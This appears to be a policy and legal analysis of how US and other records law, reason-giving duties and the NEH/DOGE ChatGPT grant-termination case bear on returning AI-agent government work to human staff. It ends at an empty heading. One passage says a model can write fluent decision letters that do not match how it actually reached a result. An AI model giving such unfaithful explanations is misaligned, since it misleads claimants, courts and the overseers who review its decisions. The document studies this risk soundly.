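# Recordkeeping and Reason-Giving Duties That Let AI-Run Government Functions Be Handed Back to People

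## What staff need in order to take back work from an AI agent

Government agencies have begun to give administrative work to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agency may later have to return this work to human staff, a step called a hand-back. Whether staff can take over depends a good deal on what the agency wrote down and kept, which is governed by three bodies of rules. Records law determines which documents an agency must preserve, duties to give reasons require it to explain its decisions, and documentation standards set out what the builders and users of a technical system must record about it. Lawmakers and standards bodies wrote these rules mostly for other purposes, so it is an open question how much of what a new team needs they secure.

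### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a federal benefits office has let AI agents decide claims for three years. The agents read each application, write to claimants for missing papers, look up earnings, apply the rules and send the letter that grants or refuses payment. One day the agents stop, and human staff must take over 6,000 open claims. Few of the staff have ever decided a claim by hand.

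The example doesn't depend on why the agents stopped, but there are realistic causes. In April 2026 US agencies had to bring their "high-impact" AI uses into line with minimum risk practices or stop using them, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The label covers AI that serves as the principal basis for an agency's decision or action, which seems to clearly include an agent that decides claims. Cost could also lead an agency to stop using agents. In ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, predicts a significant slowdown in federal AI use as introductory discounts end.

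To carry on, the staff need six things:

1. The rules in force. Anyone can look up the statute and the regulations, but the office also worked with internal policies and thresholds, and it changed them over the three years. Staff need today's version and, for older claims, the version that applied at the time.
2. The state of each open case: what the claimant has sent, what the agents asked for, which deadlines are running, what the office has promised.
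3. The reasons for past decisions, so that staff can defend them on appeal and treat the next similar claim alike.
4. The working procedures, meaning the order of the steps, who has to sign, which system takes which entry.
5. Usable data. The files must be on a system the office can get into, in a format its software can open, with labels that a newcomer understands.
6. Know-how, the practical ability to do the job, including the part its holders cannot fully put into words.

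Missing records usually come to light sooner than missing reasons or know-how. A claimant who sent in a payslip last week will notice within days if the new caseworker cannot find it. Missing reasons may stay hidden until the first appeals arrive, or until a caseworker gets a claim much like one the agents refused a year ago and cannot tell why they refused it. A lack of know-how may show up only as slow work and odd decisions, never as a gap in the files.

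### What an agent is, and what it leaves behind

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that not only create content but also "operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks" and make decisions as conditions change. The core of such a system today is usually a language model, which takes in text and computes the text to follow it, and ordinary software runs the model. When a claim reaches the invented office, this software puts together a prompt, the text the model receives for that case. The prompt contains the application, the claimant's papers and perhaps some passages of the regulations found by a search. The software adds the standing instructions, which the office wrote once for all its cases. The model's output may be a request to use a tool, such as a query to the earnings database. The software then runs the query, adds the result to the text and calls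 the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a decision, which the software enters in the payment system and turns into a letter.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action, though they present these terms as their own working vocabulary, not an established scheme. In the benefits office, text saying that the claimant's income is over the limit is an output, the choice to refuse the claim is a decision, and the entry that blocks payment is an action. The payment system will routinely record the action, but it may not record the output or the decision.

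Model weights are the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour, and a large model has billions of them. People cannot read them as rules, so nobody can open the model and find, for example, the line for refusing applicants whose income exceeds the limit. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts this with a database query, whose logic administrators can trace step by step when they get an unexpected result. When an AI system suggests that an agency deny someone a benefit, the reasoning may be harder to explain or reproduce.

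The model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, so three years of claims leave no trace in them unless somebody trains the model further on those claims. Anything the system accumulated about the office's cases is therefore in the text and data around the model, if it is anywhere. This makes a hand-back somewhat easier, because people can read text. It is harder to hand back the rules the model supplied by itself. If the standing instructions did not define "regular income", the model still had to decide whether a Christmas bonus counted. It may have decided much the same way thousands of times, following a practice that came from its weights and that no official wrote down.

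An AI agent's work leaves behind prompts and standing instructions, working notes, event logs, and letters and final decisions. The model writes working notes for its own use during a task, such as a summary of the file or a list of what is still missing. An event log, which US guidance calls an audit trail, is an automatic, time-stamped list of what the system received, did and produced. Offices put letters and final decisions in the case file long before they had AI, but they have no settled practice for keeping the other material. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that a National Archives memo of August 2026 mainly leaves each agency to determine which AI material is a federal record. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed officials at six German agencies and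 found that few of the agencies had logging requirements specific to AI. The sample is small, with six people who all came from one certificate course on AI that the first author coordinated. But people who sign up for such a course probably come from the more attentive agencies, so these requirements may be even rarer elsewhere.

### One record, three uses

People consult the records of administrative work for three purposes. Auditors, courts and legislators use them to establish who did what and under which authority, so that they can hold officials to account. People affected by a decision use them to understand the reasons for it and decide whether to appeal. Successors use them to continue the work.

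Suppose the invented office has refused a claim. An auditor can use the forty time-stamped lines in the event log to establish that the agent checked the earnings database before it refused, and which version of the instructions it was running on. The claimant can't use those lines, but her letter says her income was over the limit in March and April, so she can get out her payslips and dispute the figure. A new caseworker with a similar claim learns little from the letter, because it doesn't mention how the office counts a one-off bonus. A good desk manual would explain that, but it would not show what happened in this claim.

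Real reporting requirements show the same mismatch. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects agencies' reports on their AI, asks extra questions about high-impact systems in full operation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists questions on testing before deployment, an impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training for operators, a fail-safe, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. Nearly all of these are useful to an overseer, and the one on appeals matters to the person affected. None covers whether staff could do the work without the system. The fail-safe question comes closest, but a switch that halts the agents might well satisfy it and still leave the 6,000 claims open.

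### How much government work agents did in late 2026

The main official US figures cover uses of AI of every kind, from text summarisers to predictive models, so they are at best indirect evidence about agents. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 2,133 a year earlier, according to Smith (2026), *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Smith calls this more than a doubling, but it is a rise of 69%. The number of agencies also differs by source, with 56 in Smith and 41 in Brookings. The total excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage of development were still pilots or not yet deployed. In all, 445 uses were labelled high-impact.

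Both the growth in reported AI uses and their total should be read with some caution. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from changes in reporting, not from any major change in actual use. The FBI's numbers understate its use. It listed 50 uses in January 2026, and by August its chief AI officer put the approved total at 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). How many entries in the federal inventory are agents depends on how agencies classify them, which is a matter for the audits.

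Just over half of the AI uses that the Social Security Administration reported (17) support service delivery and benefits processing. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Automated Decision Support system helped cut the average time for a claim from 141 days to 81 (FedTech, *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers*, 2026). The department reported 94% accuracy for single issues and 83% for whole claims. Staff who took over such a caseload would inherit its errors as well as its open files.

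The evidence on agents in the strict sense comes mostly from trade press and vendors' statements. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) describes agents that help Food and Drug Administration staff with meetings and product reviews, collect patient information at a VA contact centre, and process requests in three offices of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An executive of Salesforce, the IRS's supplier, said its agents would not pay out money or make final decisions. In a survey sponsored by another vendor, 15% of federal technology executives said their agencies had implemented agentic AI, and 53% said they were exploring or piloting it. None of these accounts describes an agent that makes the final decision on a benefit claim, so the invented office is some way ahead of documented US practice.

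In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates Cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years (The National, *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, 2026). Two central bodies, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, have set themselves a target of 75% (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*). In November the Cabinet approved a strategy under which at least 90% of the agentic systems are to run on secure government infrastructure and 80,000 federal employees are to be trained in AI (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). These figures are all targets. A finance company's technology chief, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex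 areas remain constrained. The infrastructure target could help with one of the six needs, usable data. The training target covers skill with AI rather than skill at the work the AI has taken over.

All six needs assume that there are people to take the work back. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after staff cuts, and that agents should "do the work, and then report back to us". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also quotes an adviser at Customs and Border Protection who wants to keep humans in the loop, so Rojas's statement is one official's view and not federal policy. Even where people remain, there may be too few of them. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid receives 4 to 5 million claims a day, has roughly 500 fraud investigators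 and screens the claims with about 250 AI models, according to FedTech. If the models stopped, each investigator would have at least 8,000 claims a day to screen, which is too many however good the records are.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Statutes, official guidance and court rulings establish what records an agency must keep and what it must explain, but they are poor evidence of what agencies do. Standards for logs and technical files have the same limit, though they show what a well-documented system would contain. Audits of the public registers and inventories are better evidence of practice, but only for the parts of government that publish them.

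The evidence on whether a successor could use the material is experimental or historical. Researchers can test whether an AI system's stated reasons predict its later decisions, though they usually do this on test tasks rather than real claims. Projects that write legal rules as program code, or keep working knowledge as text, give some idea of how much of that knowledge can be stored outside a model's weights. Studies of published decisions bear on whether a reader can work out an office's practice from its past cases. The closest evidence to a hand-back comes from histories of policy rules embedded in old government software, data that was hard to recover from a vendor, and people who had to take over a job at short notice. However, these histories mostly concern older systems or human predecessors, and takeovers that went badly are more likely to have led to a report. Research on how much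 of a skilled job people can pass on in writing addresses the sixth need, know-how, which good files may not meet.

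## What records law requires agencies to keep

The hypothetical benefits office is a federal agency, so the Federal Records Act governs what records it must still hold when the AI agents stop. Section 3101 of title 44 of the US Code, in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies*, requires the head of every agency to make and preserve records that adequately document its "organization, functions, policies, decisions, procedures, and essential transactions". The records must also contain the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of people directly affected by the agency's work. The duty covers making records as well as keeping them, so an office whose agents refused claims without recording why could be in breach even if it had deleted nothing.

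The Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) lists six purposes that an agency's records must serve. One is to "facilitate action by agency officials and their successors in office", and others include scrutiny by Congress and the protection of people's rights. The clause on successors is about as close as US records law comes to requiring that a hand-back be possible. But it only requires agencies to prescribe records with successors in mind, with no test of whether a successor could work from them. Judge John Bates relied on the same idea in an opinion on a separate statute, the Presidential Records Act, writing that access to presidential records lets future presidents "pick up where their predecessors left off" (quoted in Polantz and Sneed, 2026, *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies*).

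Section 3301 sets two conditions for information to be a federal record. First, the agency must have made or received it under federal law or in public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of the agency's activities or for its informational value. Most disputes are about the second condition, and under the regulations the agency judges what is appropriate.

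An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Each schedule identifies a class of records and sets how long to keep them. General Records Schedules cover types that most agencies have, such as system documentation, and each agency writes its own schedules for the rest. Non-records need no schedule, so staff can throw them away at any time. So whether an item counts as a record often matters more than the retention period. If the agency cannot tell, the regulations require it to treat the item as a record.

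### The August 2026 memo

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo of 21 August, applies these rules to AI. Its first principle is that use of an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. What the agency later does with the material determines its status, and the memo gives six factors:

- whether the agency used the material in official business
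- whether it relied on it in making a decision
- whether staff circulated it
- whether the agency integrated it into its systems
- whether the agency controlled it
- whether the agency has some other business or legal need to keep it

The memo doesn't say how many factors are enough or how to weigh them.

Its examples are more definite. Prompts are likely to be records if they are in an agency system and staff have circulated them or used them for an official purpose beyond personal convenience. Outputs are likely to be records if the agency saved them and used them in its business. Algorithms, models and code that the agency wrote or paid for are also likely to be records, as are copies of agency records used in training and documentation of how the platform operates. Likely non-records include query results that nobody acted on, meeting notes that one employee made as a reminder, and commercial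 software such as ChatGPT or Gemini in its standard form.

Under the memo, event logs are likely non-records at first. An agency may log everything its employees do on an AI platform, but "mere retention" of that log inside the AI system doesn't make it a federal record. An employee's log becomes a record if, for example, the security department captures it and uses it to investigate misuse. Similarly, material that a third-party platform "passively retained" on a vendor's servers is not necessarily something the agency has received, unless someone downloads or captures it and uses it for official purposes.

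Agencies need to keep some records only briefly. The memo describes a transitory record as one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it once the later record exists. The schedule that the memo relies on, the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), is stricter. It excludes from both categories anything an agency needs to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". It also requires that an intermediary record exist solely to create the later one, and that the agency keep it for as long as its business needs it. A records officer who followed only the memo could delete more than the schedule allows.

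All other records follow the schedule for their content, so an AI-written email has the same retention period as any other email. No general schedule yet covers agencies' AI-use policies or training data, so agencies must keep both until they get their own schedules approved.

### How the tests fit an agent without a user

The memo lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising documents. A person starts each of these and then reads the result. In the benefits office, a claimant's application starts the work, and the first person to read any of the output may be the claimant. The National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

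Some of these tests are hard to apply to AI agents. The exclusion for personal convenience makes no sense for software, which has no memory to refresh. If one agent passes its summary of a claim to another agent that checks earnings, it is unclear whether the office has "circulated" the summary. Under the regulation on working files, it matters whether staff made them available to "employees, other than the creator", and an agent is not an employee. The regulations also define "made" as creation by "agency personnel". But the memo's definition, like the statute's, is wider and includes what "agencies" themselves create, so it would be a strain to argue that an agent's output falls outside the Act because no official typed it.

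The other factors apply well even without a user. Nearly everything an agent produces while deciding a claim serves official business, and the decision relies on much of it. By these factors, an agent's material should count as records more often than a chatbot conversation does. The memo's examples suggest the opposite, because they depend on somebody having captured the material or passed it on. Since each agency makes its own determination, two offices with identical agents could lawfully keep very different files. The rule that unclear material counts as a record should lead agencies to keep it in many of these cases, but the memo only refers them to the section containing the rule and does not repeat it.

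### Seven items from the benefits office

The table applies the memo, the schedule and the regulations to seven things that the invented office's agents used or produced. None of the three covers a case like this, so the entries are interpretations of general rules.

| Item | Likely status | May the office destroy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | Non-record, unless the office significantly modified it | Yes, and it need not hold a copy at all |
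| Standing instructions written by the office | Record | Only under a schedule |
| Prompt for one claim | Record if saved in an agency system, otherwise doubtful | Perhaps, once the decision exists |
| Working notes | Doubtful | Only if they hold no reasoning that is missing from the decision |
| Event log on the vendor's platform | Non-record until the office captures and uses it | Probably, though the rules on contractors point the other way |
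| Draft letter | Intermediary record | Usually, once the final letter exists |
| Final decision | Record | Only under the schedule for claim files |

The standing instructions are among the items most likely to be covered by records law, because the office wrote them, applied them to every claim and put its policies and procedures into them. They are also easy to keep, since they are ordinary text. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy has published its own instructions and invites other agencies to adapt them, according to its *From the Desk of the Chief Counsel* (2025). Those instructions are for analysing text, not deciding claims, but the benefits office could do the same with its own. It is less certain that the office must keep old versions. Staff need them for appeals on older claims, but the memo doesn't mention them.

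Without the commercial model, the new staff could not run test claims to see how it treats a Christmas bonus. If the office had trained the model further on its own claims, the modified model might be a record, because the memo covers commercial products that an agency modifies so much "that the coding is unique". Further training changes the model's weights but may leave its code unchanged, so it is unclear whether the model would meet this test.

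Most of the prompt for one claim is already in the case file. The prompt also shows which passages of the regulations the search found and whether a payslip that arrived on the last day was included. The memo's example of a record doesn't fit a prompt that the software sends to the vendor and never saves. The office might treat a saved prompt as an intermediary record, but the schedule rules this out where the prompt is needed as evidence of how the agent reached the decision.

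Working notes are the hardest to classify. The memo treats uncirculated rough notes as non-records only if nobody relied on them in making a decision, and the agent's decision may rest almost entirely on them. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* gives rough calculations as an example of what an agency may destroy, but it excludes early versions whose comments or annotations show decision-making that the final record doesn't capture. By this standard, the office could delete a sum of two months' wages but should keep a line recording that the bonus counted as regular income. A model may well write both in the same note, so the office would have to keep whole notes or pay someone to sort them.

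The schedule protects notes on the 6,000 open claims better than notes on closed ones. An open claim has no final decision yet, so the office may not destroy intermediary records meant to lead to one. This helps the new caseworkers only if the office treated the notes as records and the software saved them.

The rules on contractors could require agencies to keep the event log. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency must ensure that contractors who perform its functions create and maintain records of that work. The contract must provide for the government to own and receive the records needed for adequate documentation, and electronic records must come with enough technical documentation for others to understand and use them. A vendor that runs the agents that decide claims appears to come under this rule, but one that only sells access to a model may not. The memo doesn't discuss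 this. For Signal and WhatsApp, by contrast, the National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* points agencies to automated tools that capture every message. EU law goes further and requires logging for high-risk AI systems.

If an office kept only what the law clearly required, its new staff would receive the written instructions, the claimants' papers and the outcomes. The office could lose much of the record of how the model got from the papers to the outcomes, which is where any unwritten practice, such as how the model treated bonuses, would mainly appear.

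### Does the memo require too little?

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". Their concern is accountability, but new caseworkers would need the same material. The memo's emphasis on capture makes the problem worse, because an agency that saves nothing has fewer records to manage. The Act limits this somewhat, since information can be "appropriate for preservation" even if no retention policy covers it, but the agency itself decides what was appropriate.

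One argument for keeping fewer AI records is their volume. Over 3.4 million people across government were using AI in May 2026, according to an official cited by FedScoop. If each entered five prompts per working day, a modest figure invented for illustration, they would produce 17 million prompts a day. The Act calls for "economical and efficient" records management, and someone has to find the useful files among the rest. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Records Management & Artificial Intelligence* calls keeping everything "a strategy for chaos". Stored prompts can also expose personal data. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) tells personnel to minimise data collection and to design prompts that don't disclose sensitive information.

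The memo also applies a functional test, which considers what an agency did with a document and whether the agency ought to keep it. The 2009 regulations already used this test, and a general National Archives guide to scheduling applies it to records of every kind. Agencies never had to keep every pencilled note, and an idle question to a chatbot is much like one.

This defence is convincing for chatbots but much weaker for agents. An agent's prompts and notes belong to a numbered claim, so software can file them under that claim without an employee sorting them. The comparison with pencilled notes also fails. If a human caseworker threw away her notes, a colleague could still ask her what she had been thinking. An agent's weights hold no memory of the claim, so the agent could not answer that question once its notes were gone.

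### Australian, state and county rules

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats AI content that an agency creates or receives as a government record from the start. The agency then decides how long to keep it, and may destroy most prompts as routine material. The guidance is stricter about business systems that make decisions with minimal human oversight. The agency should document, as far as possible, how such a system reaches decisions in general and how it reached individual ones. The agency should capture each decision with its metadata in a proper records system, and may also need to keep the prompts, source content and other inputs. If the technology cannot supply this evidence, the agency should assess whether AI is suitable for the task.

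In the benefits office, this would probably preserve the claim prompts and perhaps the working notes. It comes closer to what a hand-back needs than the US memo does, because an agency keeps more records the more it relies on the system. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration gives similar advice. But the Australian text says only that keeping inputs "may" be necessary, so an agency that judged the risk low could keep little.

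North Carolina's public records law is broad enough to cover ordinary chatbot use. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, a blog about the state's local government law, argues that officials "make" their prompts and "receive" the outputs, so both are public records when they concern public business. Officials may still destroy drafts that aren't needed to support the analysis or conclusions of the official record, but they would have to keep a working note containing the only explanation of a refusal.

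The same analysis is relevant to logs that a vendor holds. In a 2023 case, the city of Charlotte argued that it did not possess survey responses stored on a consultant's servers. North Carolina's Court of Appeals rejected this argument because the contract entitled the city to the data in machine-readable form on request, up to three years after the contract ended. An agency with a similar clause would have a hard time arguing that it is not responsible for its vendor's logs.

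Public-record status does not guarantee that a record survives. King County, Washington's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) classifies prompts and results as public records if they concern county business. The retention period depends on the content, with six years for developing policies and procedures and none for brainstorming. But the county's Copilot chat tool keeps conversations for only 30 days by default, after which staff cannot retrieve them. To keep a conversation longer, an employee has to copy each prompt and result by hand into another document. Exporting to Word leaves out the prompts. Manual copying is tedious even for one chat, so an AI agent that handles thousands of claims would need automatic capture.

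### Freedom of information

Disclosure law uses a related test. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it at the time of the request, as the National Law Review explains. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that automatically generated browser histories did not qualify, because the agencies had not used or relied on them and employees largely controlled whether to delete them. An agent's event log is also generated automatically, but no individual employee is likely to control it, and the office may well use it to monitor the agents, so the ruling is weak support for withholding it. Logs that only the vendor holds are harder to get through FOIA, which generally doesn't require an agency to obtain private material it never acquired.

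No court had published a decision on officials' chatbot conversations by September 2026, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). Agencies have handled requests for them differently. The Texas Department of Transportation released numerous ChatGPT conversations. The federal housing department refused, citing the exemption for internal deliberations, and Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chats on similar grounds. In January 2026 Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records treated some unshared conversations as exempt personal working papers, but found that the governor's office could not use that exemption to withhold all the conversations that staff had shared or reviewed in a pilot.

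These refusals need not harm a hand-back, since an agency can withhold a record from the public and still give it to its own staff. A ruling that prompts are not agency records at all would be more worrying. It would not change the Federal Records Act, but agencies might take it as a reason to keep fewer records.

### Whether agencies comply

We cannot tell from legal texts whether agencies keep the records they should, and the available evidence comes from disputes over technology other than AI. Agency heads must notify the Archivist, who heads the National Archives, of any actual or threatened unlawful destruction of records, so enforcement depends heavily on agencies reporting themselves. In June 2025 a federal court found that the transparency group American Oversight would probably succeed in its claim that agency heads had failed to report that Signal chats were at risk of deletion.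 The finding was preliminary, and this account of it comes from American Oversight's own brief.

Records of AI use in the White House are already in dispute, though under the Presidential Records Act rather than the law that covers agencies. The Justice Department concluded in April 2026 that the Act was unconstitutional, and the White House counsel issued narrower guidance covering only email and text messages. Judge Bates put the rollback on hold in May for White House staff but not for the president, as Polantz and Sneed report. In an October letter, two senior House Democrats told the president that AI prompts and outputs "plainly fall within the definition of presidential records", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. They also asked whether his office keeps any records of its chatbot conversations.

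## What duties to give reasons require when AI decides or drafts

Records law may let the benefits office discard some material, but duties to give reasons could make up for part of that loss, because the written explanation of a decision goes into the case file, which the office has to keep. How much a new caseworker learns from the explanation depends on what the law requires it to contain.

### Two denials under US law

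The main US duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. Under section 555(e) of title 5 of the US Code, an agency that denies a written application must give prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory, in which case notice alone is enough. Section 557(c) applies only to formal proceedings, in which a statute requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing. The decision must then contain findings and conclusions, with reasons, on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. Some programmes have their own duties, such as the Social Security Act's requirement that an unfavourable disability decision discuss the evidence and give the reasons in understandable language.

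Suppose a claimant earns $1,950 a month, her employer pays her a Christmas bonus of $1,200, and the income limit is $2,000 a month. The invented office could refuse her claim with either of these letters:

- Boilerplate denial: "We have refused your claim because your income is over the limit for this benefit."
- Full denial: "Your payslips show wages of $1,950 a month. Your employer has also paid you a Christmas bonus in each of the last three years, most recently $1,200. We count such a bonus as regular income and spread it over twelve months, which adds $100 a month. Your income is therefore $2,050, and the limit is $2,000."

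The boilerplate letter may be enough under section 555(e), since it states a ground. It would fall short of section 557(c), because it contains no finding on how the office determined her income. A new caseworker learns nothing from it that isn't already in the regulations.

The full denial is far more useful, because she can learn from it that the office counts a repeated bonus and how it does the calculation. But the next claimant may have had a bonus in only two of the last three years, or for the first time, and the letter doesn't explain how the office would treat either case. Neither section required it to, since the agency has to justify only its result in the current case.

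Section 555(e) also covers only denials. If the agents disregarded another claimant's bonus and paid her, they owed her no explanation. A successor reading the denial letters would then see reasons for counting bonuses but none for ignoring them, and would need both to work out how the office decided which bonuses to count.

### Chenery and State Farm

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Government lawyers cannot defend the action later on new grounds. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, quotes the requirement that these grounds be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained".

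Courts judge an agency's grounds by the standard from *State Farm* (1983), a case about the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. A court will set an action aside as arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

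*Chenery* matters for a hand-back because appeals can outlast the agents. If the agents sent the boilerplate letter and the appeal reaches a court after people have taken over, the new staff may see a good reason for the refusal, but they cannot present it as the reason for the old decision. The court would normally return the claim to the office, which could then decide it again and give its own reasons. The agency in *Chenery* reached its original result again on new grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. So the office may still be able to refuse a claim it first refused for poor reasons, but each returned claim adds to the 6,000 already open.

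*Chenery* does not guarantee that the stated grounds are the ones that produced the decision. Courts rarely look behind a plausible explanation, although in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the reason contrived. This is a particular worry with AI agents, since a model can write a fluent letter whether or not the letter matches how it reached the result, though experiments can test for such a mismatch better than courts can.

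### The humanities grants case

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), a federal district judge in New York, describes in unusual detail what happened when officials used a chatbot to write reasons. In April 2025, staff of the US DOGE Service, a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President, ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, museums and other bodies. The grants were worth over $100 million.

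NEH staff had first rated active grants in a spreadsheet as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related topics. Two DOGE staff, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the spreadsheet. They relied on its short project descriptions and did not read the grant applications. To find more grants to end among those NEH had marked "not applicable", Fox gave the descriptions to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, with a yes or no and an explanation. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term.

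Many of the answers made little sense:

- ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because it wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience".
- It flagged repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany because they would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period.
- It flagged the digitising of old Boston Pops broadcasts because this would share "valuable cultural heritage".

Fox put the answers into the final lists under the heading "DEI Rationale". DOGE ended 1,057 grants because it had marked them as DEI, and it ended others because the Biden administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

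The grantees received none of these rationales. The form letter told them that their grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities", that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. DOGE staff drafted the letter, typed the signature of NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and sent it from addresses outside the agency. McDonald had asked the DOGE staff to spare grants whose rationale showed no DEI component, but they refused. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales.

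In court the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its own. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. She ordered the government to rescind the letters but did not require it to pay out the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

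In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) sees the ruling's key insight as that language models are tools, which agencies should not treat as decision-makers. That is a fair reading of the passage on ChatGPT, but McMahon did not decide the APA claims, so she did not rule on whether the rationales or the form letter breached a duty to give reasons.

An earlier ruling in the same litigation, from December 2025, came closer to that question. A court reviewing an agency's action under the APA works from the administrative record, meaning everything the agency's decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". The government had produced 27 documents. The court found that they contained no explanation, written at the time, of how anyone had selected the grants, and it ordered the government to complete the record. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents,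 which were the first to disclose the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

At the benefits office, the same rule would arguably cover an agent's prompts and working notes, whose status under records law is doubtful. But a court applies the rule only after someone has sued, and by then the office may have deleted the notes. In the NEH case, some material had already been lost because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used the messaging app Signal and messages had been deleted automatically. McMahon did not excuse McDonald's failure to preserve records, but she refused sanctions because the plaintiffs had shown neither that the loss harmed their case nor that anyone had meant to deprive them of evidence.

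### What a successor could learn from the NEH files

New staff who had to apply DOGE's policy to the next batch of grants would get no help from the form letter, because it gave every grantee the same reasons. The rationales look more specific, but they don't distinguish one project from another. If an "inclusive" whale exhibit counts as DEI, almost any museum project probably would too.

The grants that DOGE kept are just as hard to explain. McDonald claimed in his deposition that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why a grant for encyclopedia entries on Virginia in the Revolutionary era was kept when others were not.

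The prompt is probably the most useful document for a successor, since it contains the test ChatGPT applied. But the meaning of "DEI" came from the model's weights, much as the meaning of "regular income" did in the benefits office. To recover that meaning, a successor would have to run more descriptions through the same version of ChatGPT or infer a definition from a thousand inconsistent answers.

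These files are an extreme case. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE wanted to act quickly and pressured NEH to do so. An office that had tested its agents before using them would presumably leave better files. Court rulings can't show how common such files are, because judges see only the disputes that people bring. The NEH plaintiffs included national scholarly associations with good lawyers. A claimant who has lost a small monthly payment may never appeal, and a claimant the agents overpaid has no reason to.

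The case was also unusual because discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents and testimony, revealed the use of ChatGPT. Courts reviewing agency action normally consider only the agency's own record, and nothing in the 27 documents of this record indicated that ChatGPT had been used. Other agencies may have sent out AI-written reasons that no judge has recognised as AI-written. Even a ruling that upheld an agency's reasons would establish only that they were lawful, since no party would have asked the judge whether a new caseworker could work from them.

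### Whether an official must do the reasoning

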